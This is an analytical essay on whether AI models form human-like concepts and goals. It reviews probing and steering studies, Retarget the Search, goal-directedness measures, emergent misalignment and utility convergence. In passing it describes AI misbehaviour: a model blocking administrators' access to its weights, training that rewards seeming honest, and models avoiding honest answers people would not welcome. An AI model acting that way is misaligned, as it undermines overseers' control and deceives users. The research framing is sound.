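Researchers often score a label for a language model's feature by having another model use the label to predict which new passages will activate the feature. The score depends heavily on which passages they choose. Suppose a collection contains 5,000 photographs of dogs, and a feature labelled "dog" is active on 1,000 photographs in the collection. The 50 photographs that activate it most strongly all show dogs, but only 550 of the 1,000 do. The label is therefore 100 per cent accurate for the strongest examples and 55 per cent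 accurate for all the photographs that activate the feature. The feature also misses 89 per cent of the dog photographs, which neither percentage measures.

There is therefore no single pass rate for features. Experts in Mahner and colleagues' study could class 64 of VGG-16's 70 dimensions as visual, semantic or mixed, and 63 of the 68 human ones. These rates are high, but the test was lenient, because a dimension could pass without having one clear meaning. We also can't infer from them how many of a sparse autoencoder's thousands of features would pass. Any such figure would describe only one dictionary, since another training run may produce different features. Gerasimov and colleagues found that labels can score well even for a network with random weights, which is another reason not to treat a pass as proof of a concept.

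Researchers' choices about which concepts and features to examine make the match with human vocabulary look better than it is. Probes find only concepts that someone thought to list. When Lan and colleagues matched features across language models, they dropped pairs with no keyword in common, which would tend to exclude features with no simple verbal description. The unexplained factors in AlphaZero's later layers show how much these choices could leave out.

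### Can models trained on human text stand in for other minds?

Models trained on human text are useful for showing whether people will recognise many of the concepts in today's AI systems, but they are a poor test of whether a very different mind would have the same concepts. ChatGPT-3.5 learned from many sentences in which people treat dogs and horses as animals, so it could reproduce that grouping even if nothing in the world favoured it. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* reports that models based on language models best accounted for people's similarity judgements. We would expect this if text records how people group things, whatever the cause of those groupings.

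Image models are only partly independent of people, because people took the training photographs and, for ImageNet, chose the categories. This may be why the models have some human-like structure, but VGG-16's visual bias shows that human labels don't guarantee human-like representations.

Concepts that language models fail to learn are more informative, because the models had every opportunity to learn them from human writing. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared models with human ratings of about 4,400 words. Models trained only on text recovered aspects of meaning unrelated to the senses or movement, but not sensory or motor ones. Colour may be a partial exception, since the similarities between colour words in language models resembled those people see between colours. If human writing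 can't fully convey what a flower smells like or how it feels to kick a ball, a system with neither our texts nor our bodies has even less reason to form the same concepts.

AlphaZero is a better test because it learned without human examples, but its environment consists of 64 squares and a few kinds of piece. A more demanding test would use a system that learned by acting in a varied physical environment, without human recordings or descriptions. Even if the system had no language, researchers could give it the odd-one-out task by computing its choices from its activations, as Mahner and colleagues did with VGG-16.

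## What counts as a goal, and why goals may differ from concepts of objects

Step 5 of the inference from convergence holds that researchers can read off a model's goals as well as its other concepts. But someone who looks for goals inside a model could find any of three things:

- a concept of a goal, such as what people value
- a record of the current task, such as "book a flight to Lisbon for under £200"
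- whatever makes the system pursue an end

Suppose a company turns a language model into a travel assistant. The model needs a concept of what people value to predict that a customer will dislike leaving at 5 a.m., and a record of the task to keep track of the request. But neither explains why it picks the flight that suits the customer rather than the one that pays the company the highest commission, because an assistant that favoured commissions could have both.

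Probes can detect the first two without revealing the third. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, decoded the approximate position of the goal square from a model crossing a grid, but that position is information about the current task. Steering doesn't reveal the third either. Adding a dog direction to a model's activations makes it write about dogs, but that doesn't show it was pursuing dogs before.

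What makes a system pursue a goal may not be a representation of that goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, cite a study by Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues, who found that the brains of mice encoded progress through a task. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a mouse need not represent a goal explicitly to reach it. If networks can work this way too, a researcher could list every concept in a model and still miss its goal.

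### Concepts that depend on the thinker

In 2024 Wentworth guessed that most of his long-standing disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, came from their different views of the natural abstraction hypothesis. Yudkowsky had written in 2022 that an AI's thoughts would be "utterly alien on a staggering scale". In his reply to Wentworth he was more moderate, and expected the overlap with human concepts to depend on the kind of concept.

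Yudkowsky expected noticeable overlap for concepts that only describe and predict the natural world, and would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expected less overlap for actions and affordances. An affordance is something an object allows a particular creature or machine to do. For example, a chair affords sitting only to something whose body bends in the right places.

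Yudkowsky expected the least overlap for reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own internals. The example was "easy to understand". Easiness isn't in the environment, and an AI may have nothing that corresponds to effort. It might instead sort problems by how readily they yield to each of seven kinds of method. Yudkowsky allowed that this particular concept might be general enough for a match to exist after all, but counted human values and corrigibility as heavily reflective. (Corrigibility is, roughly, a willingness to accept correction, including being shut down.)

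Wentworth agreed that many human values are reflective, because people care about their own feelings and want some control over their own futures. By contrast, a robot that only minimises the amount of blue in the world has a goal that involves the robot only if the robot is blue.

Whether a concept is reflective also depends on who is using it. One participant in the discussion pointed out that we can restate such concepts as facts about the speaker, so that "easy to understand" becomes "easy for people to understand", which is a fact about the environment for any system that isn't a person. Another thought that we could learn to predict what an alien species finds easy, or what it values, without the faculties we use to examine ourselves. A concept that is reflective for us can therefore be predictive for a language model, and learning it should help the model predict human writing.

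A third participant applied this to values, arguing that human values and human behaviour both depend on people's internal workings, so a system that predicts people efficiently should represent their values fairly explicitly. This includes values that people struggle to express or fail to live up to. Similarly, knowing the correct answer to a mathematics problem helps to predict the mistakes that students will make on it.

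This is a good reply to the claim that an AI would lack a concept of human values, but it concerns only the first of the three things an observer might find. The participant who made it saw little reason to expect the AI's own values to resemble the ones it had learned to represent. A successful con artist, for example, needs to understand what the victim wants but need not share the victim's goals.

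It's also unclear whether "human values" refers to a single thing. Wentworth distinguishes human values from their inputs, which are the things in the world that people care about. In an earlier discussion, Wentworth put the probability that the natural abstraction hypothesis is true and covers the inputs at 85 per cent or more, but was less certain about the values themselves, mainly because they vary so much between cultures. Two people can share the concept of liberty and disagree about how much security to give up for it. A model could represent both people's values accurately, but a researcher who found them would still have to choose between them.

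Some human concepts may also rest on mistakes, and a more accurate mind would have less use for those. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* argues that manipulation is one such concept. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we attribute the act to Bob's free will, not Ahmed's. But all of Ahmed's desires have earlier causes, and even hearing the truth can change what someone wants. A system that understood these causes in detail might find no natural boundary between manipulating people and advising them.

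The essay reviews several proposed definitions of manipulation and finds none that classifies cases the way people do. One would penalise an AI for any change in a person's values compared with what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. This would discourage manipulation, but it would also discourage a helpful conversation about the history of philosophy.

If the essay is right, models that converge on an accurate picture of reality could move away from some of the concepts that matter most for safety. A model would still need the human concept of manipulation to predict what people will complain about. But it could represent the concept as a fact about people, much as an astronomer can know the signs of the zodiac without using them to explain how planets move.

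### From understanding a value to acting on it

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith agrees that an AI can know what a concept means without being motivated by it, but thinks having the concept early makes the motivation more likely. Language models first train on a vast amount of human writing, so they have concepts such as helpfulness and honesty before developers train them to behave in particular ways. Later training can attach motivation to a concept the model already has.

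Carlsmith contrasts this with evolution, which Yudkowsky and Soares often use as an analogy for AI training. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but it could not give them the explicit goal of maximising "inclusive genetic fitness", because nobody had that concept until recently. People ended up with other drives, such as hunger and lust. If an AI already has a concept of honesty, it is at least possible for training to give it honesty as a goal more directly.

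Learning human concepts early seems to make a model more likely to acquire a human-like motivation, but it doesn't determine which one. Suppose human raters reward a model for answers they judge to be honest. The model already has the concepts "honest" and "likely to seem honest to a rater", and both fit nearly all of the training examples, so it could acquire a motivation based on either.

Carlsmith still thinks that an AI's motivations could be quite strange. The argument for optimism rests partly on the idea that an AI could be safe, even if its motivations differ from ours, if it reliably refuses opportunities to seize power. An AI's good behaviour is therefore limited evidence that its goals match familiar concepts.

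Yudkowsky also doubted that machine learning could robustly direct an AI towards any end its builders chose, even if the AI had a suitable concept of that end. He suspected that this was his larger disagreement with Wentworth. Wentworth replied that they agreed on this point, and hoped instead to edit the goal directly.

### Retarget the Search

Wentworth had described one way to do this, called Retarget the Search, in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). It rests on two assumptions. One is that some version of the natural abstraction hypothesis holds, and that the AI develops an internal concept of a suitable target, such as human values, corrigibility or what the user intends. The other is that training gives the AI an internal, general-purpose search process, which looks for ways to achieve whatever goal it receives. Researchers with very good interpretability tools could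 then take three steps:

1. Find the AI's concept of the chosen target.
2. Find the search process.
3. Rewire the search process so that it pursues that target.

This would eliminate the inner alignment problem, the risk that a system's internal goal will differ from the one its developers trained it towards. It would not solve the outer alignment problem of choosing a good target. Wentworth expected that researchers would probably have to compose the target in the AI's "internal concept-language" and might have to repeat the rewiring throughout training. Wentworth also thought user intention would be easier to express than human values, and did not consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence.

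Evidence of convergence supports only the first assumption, and only partly. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* (2024) objects that an AI's concepts of what we care about may exist but be very fuzzy. Wentworth's *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) kept Retarget the Search as the intended final step. A commenter replied that concepts such as love and humour depend on the design of the human mind, so they may be less natural for an AI. An AI that predicts people would still have reason to learn these concepts, but it might not learn them precisely enough for a powerful search to pursue them safely.

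The second assumption drew the most detailed objections. In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind argued that search is inefficient. A model that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, but then most of the intelligence is in whatever proposed those plans, so changing the goal used in the final comparison may have little effect.

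Wentworth replied that a search process can generate its own shortcuts. To find a way through a maze, a program can ignore the walls, calculate the straight-line distance to the exit, and use that distance to decide which routes to explore first. This shortcut depends on the maze having distances, but it works for any destination. A general search process could therefore keep many of its shortcuts after researchers changed its goal.

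Other shortcuts depend on the goal. One commenter cited Stockfish, which combines search with specialised rules for judging who is likely to win. If its goal were instead to maximise the largest number of pawns it has at any one time, those rules and its tables of solved endgames would be useless. AlphaZero would have a similar problem, because its network would still suggest moves that help to win. Nobody would need to look for its search process, though, since its designers built that separately.

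Wentworth answered that such specialised systems are not the most dangerous ones. A general AI has to handle many new problems, and it benefits from calling the same search process on each subproblem. To redirect it, researchers would need to change only the outermost call, which sets the overall goal. Wentworth pointed to people as evidence, since we redirect their planning all the time by giving them new tasks. One colleague, for example, had at various times found housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipped books abroad in time for Christmas.

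But that example shows how easily people accept a new record of the current task, not that their reasons for accepting it sit in one place in the brain where a surgeon could replace them. Shah doubted that anyone could easily retarget an adult human, even with complete understanding of the brain and the ability to edit it. Wentworth thought it would work, though the result would be "something quite different from a human". He conceded that most people spend little time on this kind of search.

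By the end of the exchange, Shah accepted that a trained system could have the structure Wentworth described, but still expected most of its competence to be specific to its training tasks. If Shah is right, a researcher might find a good concept of human values in the system but have nothing to connect it to.

### A formal measure of goal-directedness

Another approach is to start from behaviour and ask how well a goal explains it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps us predict what it does. On their definition, a decision is goal-directed with respect to a utility function to the extent that we can predict it well by supposing that it optimises that function. A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for better outcomes.

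Suppose a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor, with cheese equally likely to be at the left or right end. The mouse can move left or right, and it goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The calculation has four steps.

1. Choose a utility function U, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. For every level of competence β, predict the probability of each move d:

   P(d) = exp(β · U(d)) / Σ exp(β · U(d′))

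   where the sum runs over all possible moves d′. If β is zero, the predicted mouse moves at random. As β grows, it becomes more certain to go to the cheese.
3. Find the β that best predicts the real mouse. Here it is log 2, or about 0.69, which gives an 80 per cent chance of going to the cheese.
4. Take the average logarithm of the probability that this model gives to the mouse's actual moves, and subtract the same average for random guessing.

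The model's average is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or about −0.50. Random guessing gives log 0.5, or about −0.69, so the mouse scores about 0.19 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two moves.

Doubling all the utilities doesn't affect the score, because the best β halves. A system always scores zero for an outcome it can't influence. The maximum score rises with the number of decisions, so a mouse that made ten such choices correctly would score 6.9. We would have more evidence that the mouse was pursuing the cheese, but it wouldn't necessarily want the cheese more. For the same reason, when MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a small simulated world, the best possible behaviour for reaching it scored lower, because more kinds of behaviour would succeed by accident.

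The score also depends on where the mouse has been. If the cheese is always on the left, "get the cheese" and "go left" predict exactly the same moves. We can tell the two goals apart only by moving the cheese:

| Position of the cheese | The mouse's behaviour | Score for "get the cheese" | Score for "go left" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always on the left | Goes left 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Left or right, equally often | Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0 |
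| Left or right, equally often | Goes left 80% of the time | 0 | 0.19 |

We would also have to test the mouse with the cheese in each position. If we put the cheese only on the right, a mouse that went left 80 per cent of the time would still score 0.19 for "get the cheese", because the measure scores reliably avoiding an outcome the same as reliably achieving it. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make the score negative for worse-than-chance behaviour, which would give −0.19 here.

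They acknowledge that a goal that fits behaviour in one environment may not fit it in another, and suggest that intervening on the environment could help separate true goals from spurious ones. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), Bellot, Richens and Everitt derive bounds on how far past behaviour alone can predict what an agent guided by a world model will do in a new environment.

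Means and ends can also be hard to separate. Suppose someone's work is linked to a planned holiday only through the money it brings in. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the person will then appear at least as goal-directed towards the money as towards the holiday. An observer could easily mistake the money for the end, and would then predict the wrong behaviour if someone offered the person the holiday for free.

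### Whether goal-directedness is objective

Rajcic and Søgaard go further and argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. On their view, a score measures only how well a system fits the formal model that a researcher has chosen for it.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples are meant to show that the definition by MacDermott and colleagues fails. If there is no cheese in the grid, wandering at random is as good a way of getting cheese as any other, so every behaviour seems optimal. The same is true of a stone, which can't move, and of a mouse that will fall into a black hole whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that the definition, without further qualification, counts every agent as goal-directed towards anything it can't influence.

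But the formula gives zero in all three cases, because no choice makes any difference to the outcome. MacDermott and colleagues describe their measure as the evidence that a set of variables provides about a goal, and point out that a lack of evidence doesn't establish that the goal is absent. A hungry mouse in an empty grid may want cheese very much, but we can't find that out by watching it there.

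A more serious problem is deciding how specific a goal is. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheddar might be after that piece, any cheddar, any cheese, or anything that relieves its hunger. It might want the cheese now, or only to claim it for later. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that whatever goal we propose, someone can add another condition and ask whether the system has the more specific goal instead.

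Experiments can rule out many of these descriptions. For example, we can offer the mouse cheddar and brie to find out whether it prefers one. Some finer distinctions will always remain untested, and the mouse may have no settled preference on some of them. But labels for features can be ambiguous in the same way, and researchers don't conclude that there are no facts about what activates a feature. Granularity means that a goal's boundaries are imprecise and that a finite set of observations can't determine them completely.

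Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice competing for the same cheese. If one walks away, the other has to judge whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, which depends on what the first mouse expects the second to do. Such calculations quickly require too much computation. This makes goals hard to measure in the real world, where AI systems deal with people and with one another, but it doesn't make goals subjective. Whether White can force a win from the opening position in chess also has a definite answer, even though nobody can calculate it.

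Their other arguments concern attempts to find goals inside a system. Two systems may implement the same goal in quite different ways, so a probe that works on one may fail on the other. This is a good reason to doubt that a single probe for goals would work on every system, but it doesn't make the goal subjective. The small networks that learned group operations used different matrices, and whether they had learned the operations was still a matter of fact.

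A goal may also depend partly on the environment. A mouse could learn to find cheese while representing it only as something yellow. Someone watching the mouse would say it was looking for cheese, but someone who could read its brain would say it was looking for yellow things. The two descriptions predict different behaviour when the mouse meets a yellow rubber block, so we can test which is better.

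Rajcic and Søgaard argue that networks don't encode goals directly. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then tried to train a probe to identify the task from the raw weights. The probe did no better than chance. But the weights determine everything a network does, and running each network on examples of both tasks would usually reveal which one it had learned. The failure shows that this way of reading the weights didn't work. A classification task is also much simpler than an end that a system pursues.

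Their remaining point is that any measurement of goal-directedness depends on choices. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue this in more detail in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They say that before deciding whether something is an agent, we have to choose where its boundary lies, which causes to consider, what makes a goal meaningful and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. We can describe any system as if it had a goal, and could even say that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.

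A measurement can depend on a frame of reference and still be objective. A train passenger is at rest relative to the seat and moving at 200 kilometres an hour relative to the track, and anyone who uses the same frame will get the same answer. Measuring goals is similar. Compare a working thermostat with one that is stuck with the heating on, in a room that is too cold half the time and too warm the other half. If the target is a comfortable temperature, the working thermostat gets the maximum score of 0.69 for each decision and the broken one gets zero. We can invent a goal for the broken thermostat, such as "keep the heating on", but that doesn't change its score for keeping the room comfortable.

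The comparison with speed is imperfect because physicists have exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, and nobody has comparable rules for goals. Abel and colleagues say it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible. A bad choice can also make the result trivial. MacDermott and colleagues note that any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for pursuing its own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would tell us little.

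So it doesn't follow that goal-directedness isn't objective. Rajcic and Søgaard are right, though, that researchers should state their assumptions, and they accept that such measures can be useful in suitable settings. In one of their examples, a language model tries to block administrators' access to its weights. Once we specify the variable and the situations to test, whether the model acts to block access is a matter of fact. It is harder to think of the right variable, since a system that strongly pursues an outcome nobody thought to measure may appear to have no goal.

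## Experiments that look for goals inside models

Researchers looking for a goal inside a model must first decide what counts as one. So far they have tried an achievement in a video game, a square on a grid, a ranking of tasks and a personality. Some of these are records of the current task, and others are patterns in what a model chooses. The more informative experiments also change the supposed goal and check whether the model's behaviour changes with it.

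### Agents that play games

The most direct attempt is *Searching for Goals*, a study of an agent that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. The agent is a small transformer with about 5 million weights and no built-in planning. It learned from rewards for achievements such as gathering resources and making tools. The researchers wanted to do a small-scale trial of Wentworth's idea of redirecting an AI's search process towards a new goal.

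They first listed goals the agent might be pursuing and trained linear probes to predict them from its activations. The probes were accurate, but probes on the agent's raw observations did just as well, because its surroundings and inventory often make the best next step clear. The researchers conclude that the agent doesn't represent goals explicitly. The comparison doesn't establish that, since a goal that is obvious from the observation could also be present in the activations. Their steering experiment is better evidence, because the agent did not pursue other goals when they used the probes' directions as steering vectors.

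They had more success with the weights.

1. Train a copy of the agent a little further with a different reward, for example only for killing cows, and penalise changes to its weights.
2. Copy the weights that changed most into the original agent.
3. Measure how well the original agent now earns the new reward.

Copying somewhere between 500 and 50,000 weights, at most 1 per cent of the total, made the original agent perform as well as the retrained one. The number is small partly because the method penalises the absolute size of changes, which tends to leave most weights unchanged.

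The researchers think they changed the strength of existing reflexes rather than the target of a plan. Training the agent to gather coal, for instance, may only strengthen habits that already help it do that. Different goals also seemed to have their own sets of weights, with no shared place to put an arbitrary new goal. All the retrained copies came from one agent, so we can't tell whether a second agent would have similar weights.

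Some other game-playing agents have more to redirect. According to *Searching for Goals*, Mini et al. found in 2023 that a maze-solving agent had a feature that only partly matched the intended goal, and that editing the feature changed the agent's behaviour. In 2024 and 2025, Taufeeque et al. and Bush et al. analysed an agent that had learned to search forwards from the current position and backwards from the goal, although nobody had built planning into it. The game it plays offers no practical way to give that search a different goal.

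A network can also look ahead without any sign of a goal. Leela Chess Zero is a chess program whose network can solve tactical puzzles in a single pass, without the usual search through possible continuations. Researchers chose puzzles that a weaker network failed, then replaced Leela's activations for one square at a time with its activations from a slightly altered puzzle. This technique, activation patching, shows which activations the output depends on. In many puzzles, one of the squares that most affected the output was where Leela's own piece would land after the opponent's reply. On puzzles with one clearly best continuation, a probe predicted that later move with 92 per cent accuracy.

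The researchers call this look-ahead rather than search, because they didn't show that the network compares several lines of play. They looked for future moves but not for a representation of winning. They also note that the network could search without such a representation, using rules of thumb specific to chess. A researcher could therefore find a plan in a network and still not know what the plan is for.

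### A language model crossing a grid

Arghal and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, a grid of text characters and asked it to reach a marked square one move at a time. They treated that square as the goal, so the goal came from the prompt.

Arghal and colleagues trained probes to label every cell of the grid from the model's activations just before it began to reason. A small neural network used as a probe was up to 76 per cent accurate, and the goal position it predicted was on average less than two steps from the true one. A linear probe reached only 39 per cent on the same grids, so they infer that the model encodes the grid non-linearly.

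The linear probe may have failed for a different reason. It received the activation vector a and a cell's coordinates (x, y) side by side, so its score for each type of cell had the form

w · a + ux + vy + constant

The difference in this score between any two given cells is the same on every grid, so such a probe could hardly locate the goal even if the model stored the goal's position along a simple direction.

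The model's plans were harder to decode than the map. A probe predicted the model's next move correctly 42 per cent of the time before the model reasoned and 66 per cent of the time afterwards. Longer sequences of moves, however, were slightly easier to decode before reasoning. The probe got the next five moves right about 7 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for random guessing. A fairer baseline would be higher, because paths across a grid often continue in the same direction.

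Arghal and colleagues also found that 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the true grid would have been right on the grid decoded from the model. They take this as a sign that many failures came from an imprecise map and not from a lack of goal-directedness. But on an open grid about half of all moves are right for a randomly placed goal, so many mistakes would count as right even on a useless map. Overall, the model's moves fitted the true grid slightly better than the decoded one (87 per cent against 83), perhaps because the probe had to choose a single cell for the goal.

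The researchers mostly failed to change the goal inside the model. They patched in activations from grids where the goal or the agent was somewhere else, but this affected the model's moves only when they patched every layer at once, at either the grid tokens or the last token before the move. Patching every layer at the grid tokens is close to showing the model a different grid, so they had not isolated a goal they could edit.

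In behavioural tests, when the grid contained a useless key, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves took it towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The probes didn't test for this attraction to keys, and someone who decoded only the prompted goal would have missed it. The researchers studied a single model and leave open whether others encode the task in the same way.

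### A direction for preference

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for preferences in the activations of two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They repeatedly had each model choose between two tasks and used the choices to give each task a utility, which is higher for tasks the model chose more often. They then trained a linear probe to predict the utilities from the model's activations, and they call the probe's weight vector the preference vector.

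On new tasks, the correlation between predicted and measured utility was 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. The probe could have achieved some of this by detecting a task's topic, so Gilg and colleagues kept the content the same and changed Gemma's role. They gave Gemma conversations in which it had already complied with either a harmful or a harmless request. The harmless conversations scored higher when Gemma was in its usual role as a helpful assistant, and the harmful ones scored higher when a prompt told it to play an evil character. Scores from a probe on a separate model that only encodes text did not reverse, so the preference vector seems to track how the current character evaluates a task as well as what the task is about.

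The researchers steered Gemma by adding the vector to the tokens that described one task and subtracting it from those that described the other. As they varied the strength, the chance that Gemma chose the first task went from about 1 per cent to 99 per cent. Steering with random directions had no effect.

Gilg and colleagues also compared seven personas, the characters a model can adopt. The evil persona's preferences correlated at −0.15 with those of the default assistant, yet a probe trained only on the assistant predicted the evil persona's preferences with a correlation of +0.24. Probes transferred between every pair of personas better than the similarity of their preferences would explain. But a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation, so the personas share some of the machinery behind their preferences but far from all of it. Gilg and colleagues found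 no clear sign of a single set of preferences underlying all the personas, as one might expect if one agent were playing them all.

Steering had no comparable effect in Qwen, and probes hardly transferred between the default assistant and a version of Qwen further trained to be a sadist. The sharing in Gemma may therefore depend on the model's size, or on creating personas by prompting rather than training.

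This is the best case so far of researchers finding something like a preference in a model and changing the model's behaviour by changing it. But what they found isn't the standard by which the model judges tasks, just as a food critic's star ratings show which restaurants the critic likes but not what the critic is looking for. Gilg and colleagues also fitted a separate vector for each model, so their results are about whether personas share a vector, not whether models do.

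### Personas and misbehaviour

The strongest internal match in this area between separately trained models concerns personas. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) computed an activation vector for each of many roles a model could play, then found the direction along which these vectors differed most. The model's usual helpful assistant lies near one end of this direction. They scored every role by its position along this direction in each of three models, and the scores correlated above 0.92 for every pair of models.

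Companies train all their chatbots to be helpful assistants, which could explain the match, but it may start before that training. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) discusses an experiment in which researchers added the assistant direction to base models, which have not had that training. The models produced more helpful human characters and more agreeable traits, so the later training seems to have built on something the models had learned from text.

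The axis is less uniform than the correlation suggests. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that within a single model, Qwen3-32B, the cosine similarity between the English assistant direction and those for 30 other languages ranged from 0.38 (Swahili) to 0.91 (Spanish). Two separate measurements for Swahili agreed at 0.89, so noise can't explain most of the gap. The two studies are compatible because two axes can put roles in much the same order and still point in different directions. But an axis found in English would give an incomplete account of the same persona in Swahili.

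Training a model further on narrowly harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, can make it misbehave on unrelated topics, which is called emergent misalignment. Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained on different harmful datasets acquire nearly the same misalignment direction, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of datasets in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*.

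| Model | Training sets compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes written as code | −0.12 |

The match was close only when both datasets were ordinary conversation. Rewriting the medical advice as code, without changing its content, weakened the match. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made that model misbehave more. So the supposedly general direction depends heavily on the form of the training data, and may partly represent a style of answer.

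Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared parts as well as shared directions. They trained three copies of a small Qwen model, one each on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. In each copy they ranked 368 attention heads by how far each moved the activations towards that copy's misalignment direction. Three heads appeared in the top five of all three copies. Restoring the top five to their original behaviour cut the rate of misaligned answers from 51 to 13 per cent in the financial copy and from 42 to 11 per cent in the sports copy. In the medical copy the rate fell only from 39 to 23 per cent, and restoring random heads lowered it to 34 per cent.

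The shared heads were also partly interchangeable. Moving their output from one copy to another restored between 59 and 119 per cent of the effect that the receiving copy's own heads had on its preference for misaligned answers. But all three copies started from the same weights, so a head in a given position already did the same job in each. All three datasets also consisted of advice, the format in which Li, Dai and colleagues found that directions match. We can't infer from this result whether two separately trained models would become misaligned through similar parts.

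There is a little more evidence for refusal. Haseeb and Tahir cite work by Arditi and colleagues, who found a direction that influences whether a model refuses a request. Bello and colleagues moved a vector that reduces refusals from one size of Gemma-2 to another. But a tendency to refuse isn't quite a goal, since a model might refuse for many reasons.

### Do models' preferences become more alike?

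In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) make the boldest claim about convergence of values. They defined a goal as a consistent ranking of states of the world and looked for it mainly in models' choices. They wrote 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 language models which of two they would prefer. They asked about each pair in both orders to cancel out any tendency to pick the first option.

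To turn the choices into utilities, they assumed that the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average μ with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. Fitting the formula to a model's choices gives one utility for each outcome, and if it predicts other choices well, the preferences are coherent.

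The formula fitted larger models better. Larger models were also less likely to have circular preferences (x over y, y over z and z over x), which occurred less than 1 per cent of the time in the largest. Linear probes could predict the utilities from activations, more accurately in larger models. Mazeika and colleagues also compared all the utilities between models and found that they were more similar in more capable models. They call this utility convergence and suggest that overlapping training data is a major cause, as it may be for convergence in descriptive representations.

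Some of the trend could come from measurement error. Suppose the real preferences of any two models agree at 0.8, whatever their size. If only 40 per cent of the variation in the small models' measured utilities is signal and the rest is noise, their measured agreement will be 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. For large models with 95 per cent signal, it will be 0.76. The utilities would seem to converge even though only the amount of noise had changed. This is a concern here because the utilities fit the small models' choices less well. A fairer test would compare the agreement between two models with the agreement between two separate measurements of the same model.

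A model's answers can also depend on how the question is asked. Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a scale with a neutral midpoint, and it chose "no preference" every time. When they removed the midpoint, it favoured some countries over others.

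This doesn't prove the ranking was an artefact. GPT-4o may have learned to give the socially acceptable answer when one is available. Also, a model with no leaning should choose each country equally often once the order of the options is averaged out. But a forced choice can produce a consistent ranking from even a tiny leaning, so consistency is a poor measure of how strong a model's preferences are.

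In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they ranked highly. They confirmed that seven models had coherent rankings, which predicted 94 per cent of new choices on average. Then they asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. A panel of other models judged pairs of entries without knowing what the writer had been promised.

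| What differed between the two entries | How often the first kind won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea to make an effort against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause against no cause | 40.5% |

The first result is no better than chance. The others show that the models could improve their work and that the promised outcome could affect it, so a ceiling on quality or insensitive judges can't easily explain the failure. The models may not have believed in the sponsor, but then it's odd that harmful causes made their work worse. On this evidence, a model can rank outcomes coherently without pursuing the ones it ranks highest. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60 per cent of the time in open-ended questions, but those questions also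 asked for a choice, such as which painting to save from a fire.

Preferences over tasks may be more practical to compare, because a model can do the task it chooses. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, gave 20 models from ten providers pairs of questions or work assignments and made them start on whichever they picked. The models ranked kinds of question fairly similarly, with a typical rank correlation of 0.79. They tended to choose explaining concepts and to avoid making ethical judgments, and all 20 avoided questions whose honest answer the person asking would not welcome.

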